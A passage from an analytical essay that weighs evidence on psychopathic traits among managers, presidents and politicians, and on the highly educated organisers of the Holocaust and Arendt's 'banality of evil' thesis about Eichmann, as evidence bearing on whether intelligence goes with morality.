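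The 0.30 correlation with strategic thinking gives the argument from human cases less support than it appears to. Since four fifths of the managers scored 3 or less, the correlation could largely reflect differences among people with hardly any psychopathic traits. The nine managers who scored 25 or more were rated better than everyone else on communication but worse on all the other measures, including strategic thinking. The managers' colleagues judged strategic thinking by things like seeing the big picture and setting long-range objectives, and Babiak and colleagues suggest that a psychopathic manager's unrealistic goals can pass for vision.

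The ratings were not fully independent either. Babiak had access to the managers' personnel records and had talked to their colleagues, so a complaint that a manager bullied his team could both raise his psychopathy score and lower his teamwork rating. The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld and his co-authors called the results preliminary for this reason.

The way the companies selected people may have created part of the gap between style and substance. Suppose a company picks people for its programme if they are either very charming or very good at their jobs. Some of the charming people will be bad at their jobs, but hardly any of the less charming ones will be, because the company would not have picked them otherwise. Charm and competence will then be negatively correlated in the programme even if they are unrelated among the staff as a whole.

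Appraisals also measure how well a manager serves the company, which may not be his main goal. If he wants a high salary and a large office, his rank is a better measure of his success. PCL-R scores were unrelated to rank (r = 0.02) and to whether the company had marked someone as having high potential, so psychopathic traits neither helped these managers nor held them back, at least among people whom their companies already thought promising. Some high scorers were vice-presidents and directors. Two were on probation, one of them for fighting with his boss, and both had started legal action against their companies.

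### Becoming a leader and being good at it

Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé pooled 92 samples. Their abstract, reprinted in Medical Brief's *Concern over psycho executives overblown*, reports that people with more psychopathic traits were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. They were noticeably worse at transformational leadership, which means inspiring followers. The advantage in becoming a leader may depend on how leadership is measured. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* reports that people with more psychopathic traits held more leadership positions, but their peers were no more likely to regard them as informal leaders.

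Men with more psychopathic traits were somewhat more likely to become leaders and were rated slightly more effective, while women with more of these traits were rated less effective and gained little or no advantage in promotion. Harms, quoted by Iowa State University, thinks men are getting away with bad behaviour. This is plausible because effectiveness was measured by ratings from bosses, colleagues, subordinates and the leaders themselves, and people may judge the same ruthless conduct more harshly in a woman than in a man.

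Landay and Harms also suggest, in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, that a moderate level of psychopathic traits may be best, since a leader with none might be too timid to make hard decisions. *Psychopathy and leadership effectiveness* later tested this idea in two samples of leaders paired with their subordinates (178 and 668 pairs) and found little support for it. The effects depended more on which psychopathic traits a leader had.

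A weak correlation between psychopathy and becoming a leader is very hard to reconcile with one CEO in five being a psychopath. Suppose leaders are the top 1% of adults in whatever it takes to rise, and that this correlates at 0.1 with psychopathy. If both follow a bell curve, about 2% of leaders will be among the most psychopathic 1% of adults. Reaching 20% would require a correlation of about 0.6. Babiak's 4% would require a little over 0.2, which is not absurd, though most people wouldn't call it weak.

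The evidence on ordinary job performance is similar. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 245 samples with 43,907 people and found that those higher in Machiavellianism or psychopathy performed worse. *Is the dark triad always detrimental to firm performance?* describes these effects as small, and the link between the dark traits and behaviour that harms an employer or colleagues as moderate. Narcissists are more likely to become leaders, which *Narcissism and Leadership* attributes to their being more outgoing, but it finds no relation between narcissism and how effective leaders are.

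Here too, supervisors' opinions may not reflect some kinds of success. The political scientist Alessandro Nai cites a study in which salespeople high in Machiavellianism sold slightly more in the short run but got much worse evaluations from their bosses. To a salesperson paid on commission, the extra sales might matter more than the evaluations.

Leanne ten Brinke, Aimee Kish and Dacher Keltner compared the personalities of 101 hedge fund managers with their investment returns, which do not depend on anyone's opinion of the manager. The researchers judged personality from videos of interviews, according to the British Psychological Society. Fortune (2017) reports that the group's average return from 2005 to 2015 was 7.27%, and that managers high in psychopathy (which the article confuses with psychosis) fell short of it by 0.88%. If these are annual figures and the shortfall is in percentage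 points, $1 million would have grown in ten years to about $1.86 million with the more psychopathic managers and $2.02 million with an average one.

This is good evidence against the idea that ruthless people make better investors. It is less relevant to whether they are good at manipulation, because a fund manager's charm does not affect bond prices. His manipulative skill would show in how much money he persuades clients to leave with him after a bad year.

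### Presidents

*Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency* (Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues, 2012) is the most detailed study of psychopathic traits in politicians. It used ratings by 121 biographers, journalists and scholars of the 42 American presidents up to George W. Bush. Each expert filled in a long questionnaire about a president's personality in the five years before he took office. The questions covered ordinary traits such as anxiety and warmth, and Lilienfeld and colleagues used published formulas to estimate psychopathic traits from the answers. They then compared these estimates with historians' rankings of the presidents and with events such as re-election and attempts at impeachment.

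Boldness, meaning social confidence and calm under threat, was associated with better overall performance, persuasiveness, crisis handling and relations with Congress. Theodore Roosevelt scored highest on boldness and William Howard Taft lowest. The effects were small, with boldness accounting for about 3% to 6% of the differences between presidents. The figure for overall performance in one of the main surveys was 3.6%, which means that about 12 of the 21 bolder presidents would rank in the better half, compared with the 10 or 11 expected by chance.

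However, boldness differs from a lack of moral concern, and it was barely related (r = 0.16) to estimates of the interpersonal and emotional traits in Factor 1 of the PCL-R. Neither those traits nor coldheartedness, which Lilienfeld and colleagues cover in a footnote, predicted better performance in the historians' surveys. Colder presidents did worse on the pursuit of equal justice and the ability to compromise, and no better on anything else in the main surveys. Impulsive and antisocial traits were associated with impeachment resolutions and with tolerating unethical behaviour by subordinates.

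The presidents did score higher than ordinary people on the Factor 1 traits, with the average president above roughly three quarters of the comparison sample. They were about average on impulsive and antisocial traits. This is some evidence that manipulativeness or callousness helps people reach the presidency, or at least doesn't stop them. Presidents with more of these traits were also more likely to have won by a landslide. But the questionnaire was designed for relatives, friends and acquaintances to fill in, and they may well give kinder ratings than historians do.

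### Senators and candidates

Ten Brinke and her colleagues also studied the United States Senate. According to Pacific Standard's *Virtue, Vice, and the U.S. Senate*, they collected 502 video clips of 151 senators speaking between 1989 and 1998, and had assistants look for signs of virtues, such as courage, and vices, such as emotional detachment. They measured influence by how many colleagues a senator persuaded to co-sponsor bills. *Virtues, Vices, and Political Influence in the U.S. Senate* reports that virtuous senators gained influence after they took on leadership roles, while those who showed signs of psychopathy gained none or lost some.

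Co-sponsors are a good measure of alliance-building, which is part of strategic intelligence. The measure of character is much weaker, because the assistants coded nonverbal behaviour in public speeches, where a skilled manipulator would try to look brave and humane. The study shows that senators who look callous don't gain from leadership, but the assistants could easily have classed a callous senator with a warm manner as virtuous.

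*The Electoral Success of Angels and Demons* (Nai, 2019) found a different result in elections. It used ratings from more than a thousand experts of 122 candidates in 55 national elections between 2016 and 2018. Candidates whom the experts rated as more psychopathic did better, as did those rated as more conscientious and more open to new experience. Machiavellianism was not linked to better results. Psychopathy could help candidates win votes by making them seem tough, but hurt them later when they need colleagues to cosponsor their bills.

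*The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) used a larger set of such ratings and found that leaders with autocratic tendencies scored higher than other leaders on all three dark traits. The autocratic group had only 14 leaders, among them Putin, Erdoğan and Orbán. The comparison is also partly circular, because an expert who knows that a leader has jailed his opponents will probably call him both autocratic and callous.

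### Rating people from a distance

Very few politicians take personality tests for researchers. *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025) covers 40 studies of dark traits in real politicians. Four fifths of the studies relied on ratings by experts or other observers, and only 17.5% involved politicians directly. Half were about the United States. The traits were associated with both good and bad outcomes, depending on the setting.

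American psychiatrists have a professional rule against commenting on the mental health of someone they have not examined. They adopted it after a magazine published psychiatrists' claims that Barry Goldwater, a presidential candidate in 1964, was a megalomaniac. Nai thinks the rule is too strict for research, since public behaviour is informative and observers tend to agree about people's personalities. But experts on a candidate have mostly watched the same speeches and read the same newspapers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had separate sources. Nai says that his ratings may capture a candidate's reputation instead of their character.

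Knowing how a career turned out can also affect the ratings. Scientific American's *Would You Vote for a Psychopath?* describes a project in which biographers answered 56 questions on behalf of historical figures, and Hitler scored very high. It is hard to imagine a biographer setting aside what Hitler did while answering. Lilienfeld and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by asking experts about the years before each presidency, but the experts still knew which presidents had been great. For the Factor 1 traits, ratings of the same president by different experts correlated at only 0.31, and six presidents had just one rater.

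Studies of managers more often have people rate themselves. *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, a 2026 review of research on organisations, reports that most studies used questionnaires given only once. Such studies can't show whether callous people get promoted or whether power makes people callous. To find out, researchers would have to measure young employees' traits before their first promotion and follow everyone, including those who are never promoted. Studies of presidents and fund managers leave out the callous people who failed on the way up, so they can show that callous people can succeed, but not how often they do.

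Günter Stahl and two colleagues chose executives for proven wrongdoing rather than success. WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* reports the researchers' PCL-R ratings of six chief executives at the centre of huge corporate scandals, including Jeffrey Skilling of Enron and Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom. All six scored above the population average but below 30, the threshold for psychopathy. These scores are weak evidence about their consciences, since an organised person without a history of delinquency can hardly reach the threshold. All six showed Machiavellian tendencies, but the researchers found no sign of dark behaviour in the executives' childhood or adolescence, and little outside work. They found that the companies had weak internal controls, badly designed incentives and strong pressure on top managers to conform.

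## Highly educated perpetrators of the Holocaust

Historians of the Holocaust also start from proven wrongdoing, but they have hundreds of perpetrators to study, while Stahl had six executives. Murdering about six million Jews across a continent took planning, deception and constant negotiation between rival offices. The organisers were highly educated, although just after the war many people thought of SS men as thugs. Eugen Kogon, a former prisoner in Buchenwald, portrayed SS men as primitive, badly educated and unable to hold down normal jobs.

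### The Reich Security Main Office

Heinrich Himmler, head of the SS, created the Reich Security Main Office (RSHA) in September 1939 by merging the SD, the Nazi Party's intelligence service, with the Gestapo and the criminal police. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Reich Security Main Office (RSHA)* describes how the office organised deportations from across Europe, developed ways of killing people with gas, and sent out the Einsatzgruppen, mobile squads that shot Jews and others behind the eastern front.

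About 3,000 people worked for the RSHA in Berlin, around 400 of them in senior posts. The German historian Michael Wildt traced the lives of 221 of these leaders in *An Uncompromising Generation*. *The Evolution, Structure, & Membership of the RSHA* (Holocaust Education & Archive Research Team), which adapts one of his articles, reports that two thirds had been to university and nearly one third had doctorates. *Knowing No Limits* (Arndt, 2007) gives 50% for doctorates, but that is the share among those who had been to university. Only a few per cent of young Germans went to university at the time.

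Most of these men had risen further than their fathers. About a quarter came from families with a university background, and 60% from the lower middle class, the sons of small businessmen, craftsmen or civil servants. More than half of the graduates had studied law or political science, and 22% had studied a humanities subject such as literature, history or theology. *Remarks on Premeditation and Blind Hatred*, a review of Wildt's book, calls the leaders "unusually well educated, capable and ambitious".

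These figures refute Kogon's picture, but they don't show what share of educated people became perpetrators. Two thirds of 400 leaders is about 270 people, while German universities had more than 100,000 students in 1931 alone. Law graduates also filled the upper ranks of the German civil service, so we would expect to find many of them in any large government office.

The historian Christian Ingrao chose 80 SD officers for *Believe and Destroy* because they were graduates, among them economists, linguists, philosophers and geographers. Mieszkowski (2013) describes their careers in *The Banality of Intellect*, a review of the book. Most joined the SD between 1934 and 1938. They wrote many memos on farming, energy and industry, and studied the writings of Jews, communists and Freemasons. In 1941 the SD sent them east, where they oversaw the shooting of civilians into ditches. A minority never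 got over their revulsion. Those who stayed longest neither asked for leave nor pleaded illness to extend a holiday at home.

Ingrao concludes that these men acted more from fervour than from calculation. Mieszkowski thinks the evidence only partly supports this. About half had been active in the party before they joined the SS, and their superiors investigated only one of the 80 for suspect opinions, which would fit clever opportunists as well as sincere Nazis. Opportunists would better support the argument from human cases, because a man who never asked whether the killing was right is a clearer example of skill without reflection than one who asked and decided it was.

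### Squad commanders and the men at Wannsee

In 1947 American prosecutors charged 24 Einsatzgruppen officers with murder. The Nuremberg Military Tribunal remarked on how well educated they were. Eight were lawyers, and the others included a university professor, a dentist, an art expert and an opera singer who had given concerts throughout Germany. Walter Blume, who commanded Sonderkommando 7a, had a doctorate in law.

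These men were not a random sample of the killers. Earl's *The Nuremberg SS-Einsatzgruppen Trial, 1945-1958* explains that Telford Taylor, who organised the American trials, wanted each trial to represent a particular part of the Nazi system. Benjamin Ferencz, the chief prosecutor in this case, later said he picked defendants by rank and education because the dock had so few seats. The historian Peter Longerich's figures for Einsatzgruppe A, which operated in the Baltic, avoid this selection bias. Of its 17 leading members, 11 were lawyers, and nine of those had doctorates.

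On 20 January 1942 Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the RSHA, met 14 other officials at a villa on the Wannsee, a lake in Berlin, to discuss the murder of Europe's Jews. The killing had already begun, and DW's *Wannsee Conference* points out that the men did not decide on it that day. Heydrich wanted the ministries to cooperate under his direction. Jasch and Kreutzmüller's *The Participants* reports that ten of the 15 men had been to university and eight had doctorates, but adds that a doctorate in law or philosophy was considerably easier to get in the 1920s than it is today.

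The five who had not been to university included the three who did most to organise the deportations. Heydrich was a former naval officer, and neither Heinrich Müller, the head of the Gestapo, nor his subordinate Adolf Eichmann had finished secondary school. The meeting probably took no more than two hours, and Heydrich could soon write to the participants that their offices were in complete agreement. He got his way without a degree, so judging strategic intelligence by academic titles would have meant overlooking him.

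### Ohlendorf and his colleagues

Otto Ohlendorf, a farmer's son, joined the Nazi Party in 1925, at 18, and then studied law and economics. He worked at a research institute in Kiel before joining the SD in 1936. By 1939 he was running its domestic branch, which used a large network of informers to find out what Germans really thought about the war, food shortages and their leaders. His reports were frank enough to annoy other senior Nazis.

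From June 1941 to July 1942, Otto Ohlendorf commanded Einsatzgruppe D in southern Ukraine and the Crimea. Its roughly 600 men and some local helpers murdered about 90,000 people, by his own estimate. He later testified that his men assembled Jews by telling them they would be resettled, and that he had several men shoot at the same time so that none of them would feel personally responsible. In December 1941 the army wanted the Jews of Simferopol killed before Christmas and lent him trucks, petrol and men to do it.

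He deceived his victims, managed his men's feelings and got resources from an organisation he did not control. These skills make up strategic intelligence, and he used them for a year in very difficult conditions. In 1943 he took a senior post in the Economics Ministry, where he worked on plans for the postwar German economy.

He handled his own defence much less well. In January 1946, he testified at the trial of the main Nazi leaders and calmly described the 90,000 killings. Taylor remembered his precision and apparent intelligence fifty years later. Prosecutors used the admission against him at his own trial. He also testified that an army chief of staff had threatened to ask Berlin for his dismissal if he did not cooperate. The Nuremberg Military Tribunal concluded that he could have escaped the assignment simply by refusing. The Americans hanged him in 1951.

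Some of his colleagues protected their own interests better. Hans Rössner had been the RSHA's official for culture and art, and had complained in his dissertation of Jewish influence on a circle of German poets. After the war he became director of publishing at Piper, where he worked with the philosopher Hannah Arendt on her books for years. According to Arndt, Arendt never found out about his past. Martin Sandberger had commanded a killing unit and, by Arndt's account, shot many people himself. Politicians campaigned on his behalf because they could not believe that such an exceptionally bright man had done this. Like Myers and Everett's participants, they assumed that more intelligent people would be more moral.

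### Intelligence and personality tests at Nuremberg

In 1945 the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave an IQ test to the 21 Nazi leaders in the dock at the main Nuremberg trial. Their scores ranged from 106 to 143 and averaged 128, a score that about 3% of people reach. Eighteen of them scored at least 120, when we would expect two in a random group of that size. Hjalmar Schacht, who had run the central bank, scored highest at 143. Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who had governed the occupied Netherlands, scored 141 and Hermann Göring 138.

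Gilbert had to use a translated test with American norms. The test also compares people with others of the same age, so Schacht, who was 68, could reach 143 with fewer right answers than a younger man. A bigger problem is that the scores are weak evidence about the people who organised the murders. The court acquitted Schacht. Ernst Kaltenbrunner, who took over the RSHA in 1943, scored 113, the second lowest of the 21. Himmler and Heydrich died before they could be tested. Ministers, generals and ambassadors probably have above-average IQs in most countries, so the high average may show only that Nazi Germany was no exception.

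Gilbert and the psychiatrist Douglas Kelley also gave the defendants the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in a set of inkblots. Gilbert thought several of the leaders were abnormal and described Göring as an aggressive psychopath, but Kelley thought people like them could be found in any country. When the psychologist Molly Harrower sent the records to other experts soon afterwards, none would give an opinion.

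In 1975 Florence Miale and Michael Selzer published their own reading of 16 of the records and found most of the men severely disturbed. But they knew whose answers they were reading. Harrower then mixed some of the Nazi records with those of other people, including clergymen, and removed the names. The experts she consulted could not pick out the Nazis. In 1995 she and three colleagues published a more systematic rescoring and found no personality type common to the defendants.

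Rorschach tests are a poor way to find out whether the Nazi leaders were psychologically normal, though people often cite the blind readings as proof that they were. James Wood, Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues later pooled studies of prisoners and found that most Rorschach scores barely distinguish psychopathic people from others. Experts would therefore probably have failed Harrower's test even if half of the defendants had been psychopaths. Her result does undermine Miale and Selzer, since experts who didn't know whose records they were reading seem not to have found the disorder that Miale and Selzer found so easily.

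### Whether the best minds rejected Nazism

Aaronson thinks that first-rate minds mostly rejected Nazism, and he treats the Second World War as an enormous test of the orthogonality thesis. He thinks the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted smarter and more thoughtful people. Dung defends the thesis but grants that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, and says this arguably confirms a link between intelligence and competence in moral thinking.

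Many educated Germans joined the Nazi Party. The historian Michael Kater estimated that about 45% of German physicians joined, compared with roughly 10% of all Germans. The gap would be smaller if physicians were compared with adult men, since most physicians were adult men and that group was more likely to join. Few professors were members before 1933, but most university teachers probably were by the end of the war.

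Students turned to Nazism earlier than most people. The Nazi student league took control of the national student union in July 1931, when the party's best result in a national election was 18%. The Holocaust Education & Archive Research Team describes how the league's activists, many of them future RSHA leaders, demanded the dismissal of all Jewish professors. A commenter under *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* was surprised that academics expect college to make students more ethical, and suggested testing whether it does. Nobody measured German students' morals before and after their degrees, but their politics don't suggest that university made them more ethical.

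Many physicians and lecturers joined the Nazi Party to advance their careers, and the removal of Jewish colleagues created vacancies. Party membership is therefore a poor measure of belief. But this does little to support Aaronson's view that education improves people's goals, because these people put promotion ahead of the colleagues whose jobs they took.

The expulsions also distort any count of great scientists. A law of April 1933 let the government dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome civil servants, including professors. Nearly one in five university teachers eventually lost their posts, most because they were Jewish or had Jewish relatives. The economist Fabian Waldinger found that the mathematicians and physicists who lost their jobs had been more productive, on average, than those who stayed. Several of the scientists Aaronson counts on the Allied side, such as Leo Szilard, Lise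 Meitner and Hans Bethe, had fled because of their Jewish ancestry.

A fair test would include only scientists whom the Nazis would have accepted. Aaronson may still be right about most of the greatest of them, but his examples are less clear than he suggests. Max Planck, whom he counts as an opponent of Nazism, remained president of Germany's leading research organisation until 1937 while it dismissed Jewish staff. Of the two exceptions he names, Pascual Jordan joined the party but Werner Heisenberg never did. He leaves out Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, Nobel laureates in physics who had praised Hitler in print by 1924, and Oswald Teichmüller, a brilliant young mathematician who organised a boycott of a Jewish professor's lectures. Settling the matter would require choosing a list of eminent scientists without looking at their politics, then counting how many supported the Nazis and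 how many opposed them.

The outcome of the war is even harder to use as evidence that morality helps a country win. The Soviet Union did most of the fighting on land against Germany, and few would argue that Stalin's morality attracted scientists. The flight of so many physicists does show that persecuting talented people is bad strategy, but a shrewder tyrant could have kept his physicists for that reason alone, without becoming any kinder.

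### Japan and Cambodia

German universities were among the best in the world, so the Nazis could draw on an unusually large number of highly trained people. Other governments have also found such people willing to organise atrocities. Shirō Ishii, one of Armstrong's examples, was an army doctor with a doctorate from Kyoto Imperial University. He toured foreign laboratories, came home convinced that Japan needed biological weapons, and persuaded senior officers to pay for them. In the 1930s he built Unit 731, a large research complex near Harbin in occupied China, and recruited scientists from Japan's leading medical schools. They infected prisoners with plague and other diseases, froze their limbs and cut some of them open alive. It is usually estimated that about 3,000 prisoners died there, and attacks with the unit's germs killed many more people in Chinese towns.

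After the war, Ishii and his colleagues gave their results to American investigators in return for immunity from prosecution, and he died at home in 1959. He was probably a better strategist than Ohlendorf, since he won over his superiors and then his former enemies. He was also lucky, because the Americans wanted the data for their own weapons programme and did not want the Soviet Union to get it.

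The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, caused the deaths of 1.5 to 2 million of the country's about 8 million people. Several of its leaders had become communists as students in Paris around 1950. Khieu Samphan, later the head of state, wrote a doctoral thesis there on Cambodia's economy. Ieng Thirith, the minister of social affairs, had studied English literature.

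Pol Pot, who led the Khmer Rouge, went to Paris to study radio electronics, but failed his exams and lost his scholarship. Like Heydrich, he outmanoeuvred people with far better degrees. Hou Yuon, who had a doctorate in economics from Paris, reportedly objected to driving everyone out of the cities, and disappeared in 1975. Hu Nim, the minister of information, had a doctorate in law. Pol Pot's security police tortured and killed him in 1977.

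## Eichmann and the dispute over thoughtlessness

Adolf Eichmann had no degree and never rose above lieutenant colonel, but people cite him more often than any other Nazi as proof that someone can do enormous harm without thinking about right and wrong. The idea comes from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who reported on his trial for *The New Yorker* and thought he was a normal man who had never realised what he was doing. Historians have since found good evidence that he was a convinced Nazi who pretended to be a dull official to save his life.

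### Eichmann's career

In *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, Arendt (1963) describes Eichmann as the son of a middle-class family in Linz, Austria, who did poorly at school and became a travelling salesman for an oil company. He joined the Nazi Party and the SS in 1932 and lost his job the next year. In 1934 he found work in the SD, which soon moved him to a new department for Jewish affairs.

After Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, the SD sent Eichmann to Vienna to force Jews to emigrate. Emigrants needed many papers, and the first usually expired before they could get the last. Eichmann put all the offices in one building. Jewish officials from Berlin compared the result to a flour mill. They said a Jew went in with a shop or a bank account and came out with only a passport and two weeks to leave the country.

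Other countries would not admit Jews without money, and Germany did not want to spend foreign currency on them. Eichmann therefore sent Jewish officials abroad to raise dollars from charities. The Jewish community sold the dollars to emigrants at two to five times the market price and used the profit to help those who could not pay. In eight months 45,000 Jews left Austria, while no more than 19,000 left Germany. Arendt says Eichmann could organise and negotiate better than other people, though the basic idea of making rich Jews pay for poor ones was not his.

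During the war Eichmann ran the Gestapo section that organised deportations from much of Europe. In Hungary in 1944, by Arendt's figures, 147 trains took away 434,351 people in less than two months, and most of them died at Auschwitz. He had few men of his own and relied on the Hungarian police, who were eager to help. After the war he escaped to Argentina. Israeli agents kidnapped him there in May 1960, a court in Jerusalem tried him the following year, and Israel hanged him in 1962.

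All this is strong evidence that Eichmann could organise, but weaker evidence that he could persuade, because the Jewish leaders he negotiated with knew he could send them to a concentration camp. The dollar scheme was a better test of persuasion. German finance officials objected that it amounted to devaluing the mark, and he got his way even though he could not threaten them.

### What Arendt meant by the banality of evil

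Arendt put "the banality of evil" in her subtitle but used the phrase only once in the original text, as the philosopher Christoph Menke notes in Public Seminar's *Arendt Eichmann and Thoughtlessness* (2015). According to Luban's *Arendt After Jerusalem*, she did not define it until 1971, when she used it to mean evil committed on a gigantic scale by someone with no particular wickedness, mental illness or ideological conviction, whose only distinctive trait might be extraordinary shallowness.

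Arendt used "banal" to describe Eichmann and his motives, not the murders. She thought that the Holocaust was an unprecedented crime and that Eichmann deserved to hang. She rejected both the excuse that he was a cog in a machine and the idea that there is an Eichmann in everyone. She also didn't think all Nazis were like him. Luban points out that she used the word "monsters" for the men tried for crimes at Auschwitz and thought some were sadists.

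Hannah Arendt wrote that Eichmann "was not stupid" and blamed "sheer thoughtlessness". The philosopher Judith Butler (2014), in *Hannah Arendt's challenge to Adolf Eichmann*, explains that Arendt did not deny that he was conscious of what he was doing, but reserved the word "thinking" for something more reflective. In Arendt's account, he lacked the ability to look at anything from another person's point of view. She linked this inability to his use of the same stock phrases whenever he described an important event.

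Arendt's best evidence comes from the police interrogation. Over months of questioning by Avner Less, a Jewish officer from Germany, Eichmann repeatedly complained that he had never made colonel in the SS, as if Less would sympathise. He also told Less about visiting Berthold Storfer, a Jewish official he had worked with in Vienna, in Auschwitz. Eichmann arranged for Storfer to sweep gravel paths there, with permission to sit on a bench. Storfer was dead six weeks later, yet Eichmann remembered the visit as a normal, human meeting that had given him great joy.

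Eichmann may have told the Storfer story to make himself look kind. But anyone who had imagined how it would sound to a German Jew would have kept quiet about it, so the story supports Arendt's claim that he was thoughtless even if he was lying.

Eichmann needed theory of mind for his work, so Arendt cannot have meant by "thoughtlessness" that he lacked it. In Vienna he saw what Jewish leaders feared and what foreign consulates required, and he planned accordingly. He used other people's wishes as information, but seems not to have considered that they might be reasons to stop.

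Arendt's claim that Eichmann was normal has less support. She reports second-hand that half a dozen psychiatrists had found him normal, and that one joked Eichmann was more normal than the psychiatrist himself was after examining him. In another second-hand account, the prosecutor, Gideon Hausner, later wrote that psychiatrists had found a sadistic man with an insatiable urge to kill.

### Thinking as a conversation with oneself

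In her essay "Thinking and Moral Considerations" (1971), Arendt asked whether the habit of thinking could itself keep people from doing evil, whatever conclusions they reached. Her model was Socrates, who said he would rather have the whole world disagree with him than be at odds with himself. On this view, thinking is a silent conversation with oneself, so a murderer can forget what he did only if he avoids thinking.

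She also believed that thinking weakens rules people have never examined. Much of respectable Germany adopted a new moral code under Hitler and returned to the old one just as easily in 1945. Someone who refrains from killing only out of habit can learn a new habit, whereas someone used to questioning rules is more likely to judge the case in front of him. Clichés make it easier not to think. *Hannah Arendt Exploring Thinking and Moral Behavior* (2017) quotes her remark that they protect us against reality, meaning the demand that events make on our attention.

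This is plausible for people who do wrong out of habit while holding other values that condemn it, but much less so for people whose values approve of the wrong. A convinced Nazi could examine his day's work every evening and feel no conflict with himself. The philosopher Joseph Beatty made the related objection that Arendt cannot assume thinking leads to respect for other people, since she herself says it produces no positive results.

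In *Thoughtlessness Revisited*, published in the Jewish Review of Books, the historian of ideas Richard Wolin traces Arendt's notion of thoughtlessness to her teacher, Martin Heidegger. Heidegger is an awkward example for her view, because few people have thought harder about thinking, and he joined the Nazi Party in 1933. Arendt could reply that he did not think about his own conduct. But if doing wrong is enough to show that someone has not really thought, no case could count against her view.

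Luban says Arendt was at least as interested in people who resisted, such as Anton Schmid, a German sergeant who saved about 250 Jews before the army executed him. But Schmid told his wife in a last letter that he had only acted as a human being, which suggests he acted from quick sympathy more than long inner debate. Luban also concedes that Arendt never gave a full argument that thinking and conscience go together.

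### Eichmann's appeal to Kant

During his interrogation Eichmann suddenly declared that he had lived his whole life by Immanuel Kant's moral principles. At the trial Judge Yitzhak Raveh asked him what he meant. Under Kant's categorical imperative, people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. A thief fails this test because he wants to keep what he has stolen and so cannot want everyone to steal.

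Eichmann gave a roughly correct version of Kant's categorical imperative and said he had read the *Critique of Practical Reason*. He then said he had knowingly stopped living by Kant's principles once he had to carry out the Final Solution, and had consoled himself with the thought that he was no longer master of his own actions.

Arendt thought Eichmann had unconsciously replaced Kant's test, rather than simply dropping it, with something like the version published by Hans Frank, who governed occupied Poland: act so that the Führer would approve if he knew of your action. Under this rule, a good citizen would go beyond obeying orders, making Hitler's will his own and looking for ways to carry it out. Arendt thought this explained much of the thoroughness of the killing.

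Luban finds that Arendt stretched Eichmann's words a little. Eichmann had spoken of a version of Kant for the little man's domestic use, which required only obeying the law and leading an orderly life. Luban also reports two less generous readings of the testimony. The historian Deborah Lipstadt takes it as a confession that Eichmann always knew he was doing wrong, and the philosopher and historian Bettina Stangneth thinks he was lying. If Lipstadt is right, he had made the judgement Arendt thought he was incapable of making.

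Some of his other testimony fits Arendt's reading better. He had helped a half-Jewish cousin and a Jewish couple from Vienna, and in Jerusalem he was still apologetic about having done so and said he had confessed to his superiors. EHRI's *Eichmann Trial*, a guide to film of the hearings, describes him explaining that he had objected to sparing one Jewish man because one exception would lead to others, until the whole system collapsed.

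These statements are fairly credible because they could only hurt his defence. They suggest that he could follow a principle consistently and feel guilty when he broke it. In that respect he resembles the car dealer who admits a gearbox fault because his father taught him to. Eichmann had a sense of duty but did not examine the rule he felt bound to follow.

### The interviews in Argentina

In 1957, in Buenos Aires, Eichmann gave a long series of recorded interviews to Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS. He hoped to turn them into a book of his own. In one speech to Sassen's circle, he said he would have been satisfied if Germany had killed all 10.3 million Jews Nazi statisticians had counted. He agreed that he had been a cautious bureaucrat but said he had also been a fanatical warrior fighting for his own blood.

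Arendt had seen only the extracts that *Life* magazine published in 1960. For *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011, English translation 2014), Stangneth worked through the surviving tapes and transcripts and Eichmann's own notes. She describes an ambitious, vain man who was proud of what he had done and still believed in it. In her view, the Eichmann Arendt saw in Jerusalem was little more than a mask.

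The British historian David Cesarani had already challenged Arendt in a biography first published in 2004. He thought Eichmann had learned to see Jews as an enemy through his work in the SD, rather than starting out as a fanatic, and had then chosen to act on what he had learned. Cesarani also complained that Arendt had missed most of Eichmann's testimony and relied on transcripts.

Some evidence suggests that Arendt saw what she expected to see. *Arendt, Eichmann and the Politics of the Past* reports that she had formed her view of Nazi criminals as respectable family men well before 1960. Months before the trial, she wrote to a friend about Eichmann's "bizarre vacuousness". But many people without such a theory had the same impression. In The Forward's *Taking the Banality Out of Evil*, Stangneth says that reporters in 1961 commonly saw him as a man without convictions, and that one called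 him a pathetic weakling.

According to Nizkor's *Judgment in the Trial of Adolf Eichmann*, the judges considered whether Eichmann had acted under compulsion, obeyed with indifference like an automaton, or inwardly agreed with his orders, and concluded that he had agreed. Wolin argues in the Jewish Review of Books' *Arendt, Banality, and Benhabib* that Arendt could have reached the same conclusion, because plenty of evidence of Eichmann's antisemitism was available at the time.

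Some of the evidence is in Arendt's own book. By the autumn of 1944 Himmler wanted to stop the killing because he hoped to negotiate with the Allies. Bombing had cut the railways, so Eichmann organised marches of Jews from Budapest to the Austrian border. When Himmler's order to stop the deportations arrived, Eichmann threatened to ask Hitler for a new decision. Arendt thought he had acted out of conscience, because he regarded Hitler's word as law and Himmler was breaking it. But someone who hated Jews would have done the same, and her explanation seems much less likely now that we have Eichmann's words from 1957.

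### Whether a committed Nazi can be thoughtless

*Arendt on Trial* (2014) summarises two replies to Arendt's critics, by the political theorists Roger Berkowitz and Seyla Benhabib. Both say that the critics have misunderstood Arendt's thesis and that Stangneth's evidence leaves it intact. In their view, a fervent Nazi can be thoughtless in Arendt's sense because his ideology gives him ready-made answers, so he never has to consider what he is doing from anyone else's point of view.

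This is a good reply to anyone who thinks strong beliefs prove reflection, because people can hold a doctrine passionately without ever having questioned it. But it changes Arendt's thesis. She wrote in 1963 that Eichmann was not indoctrinated, and her 1971 definition excludes ideological conviction. Berkowitz and Benhabib can still call Eichmann thoughtless, but they have to give up much of what Arendt meant by banality.

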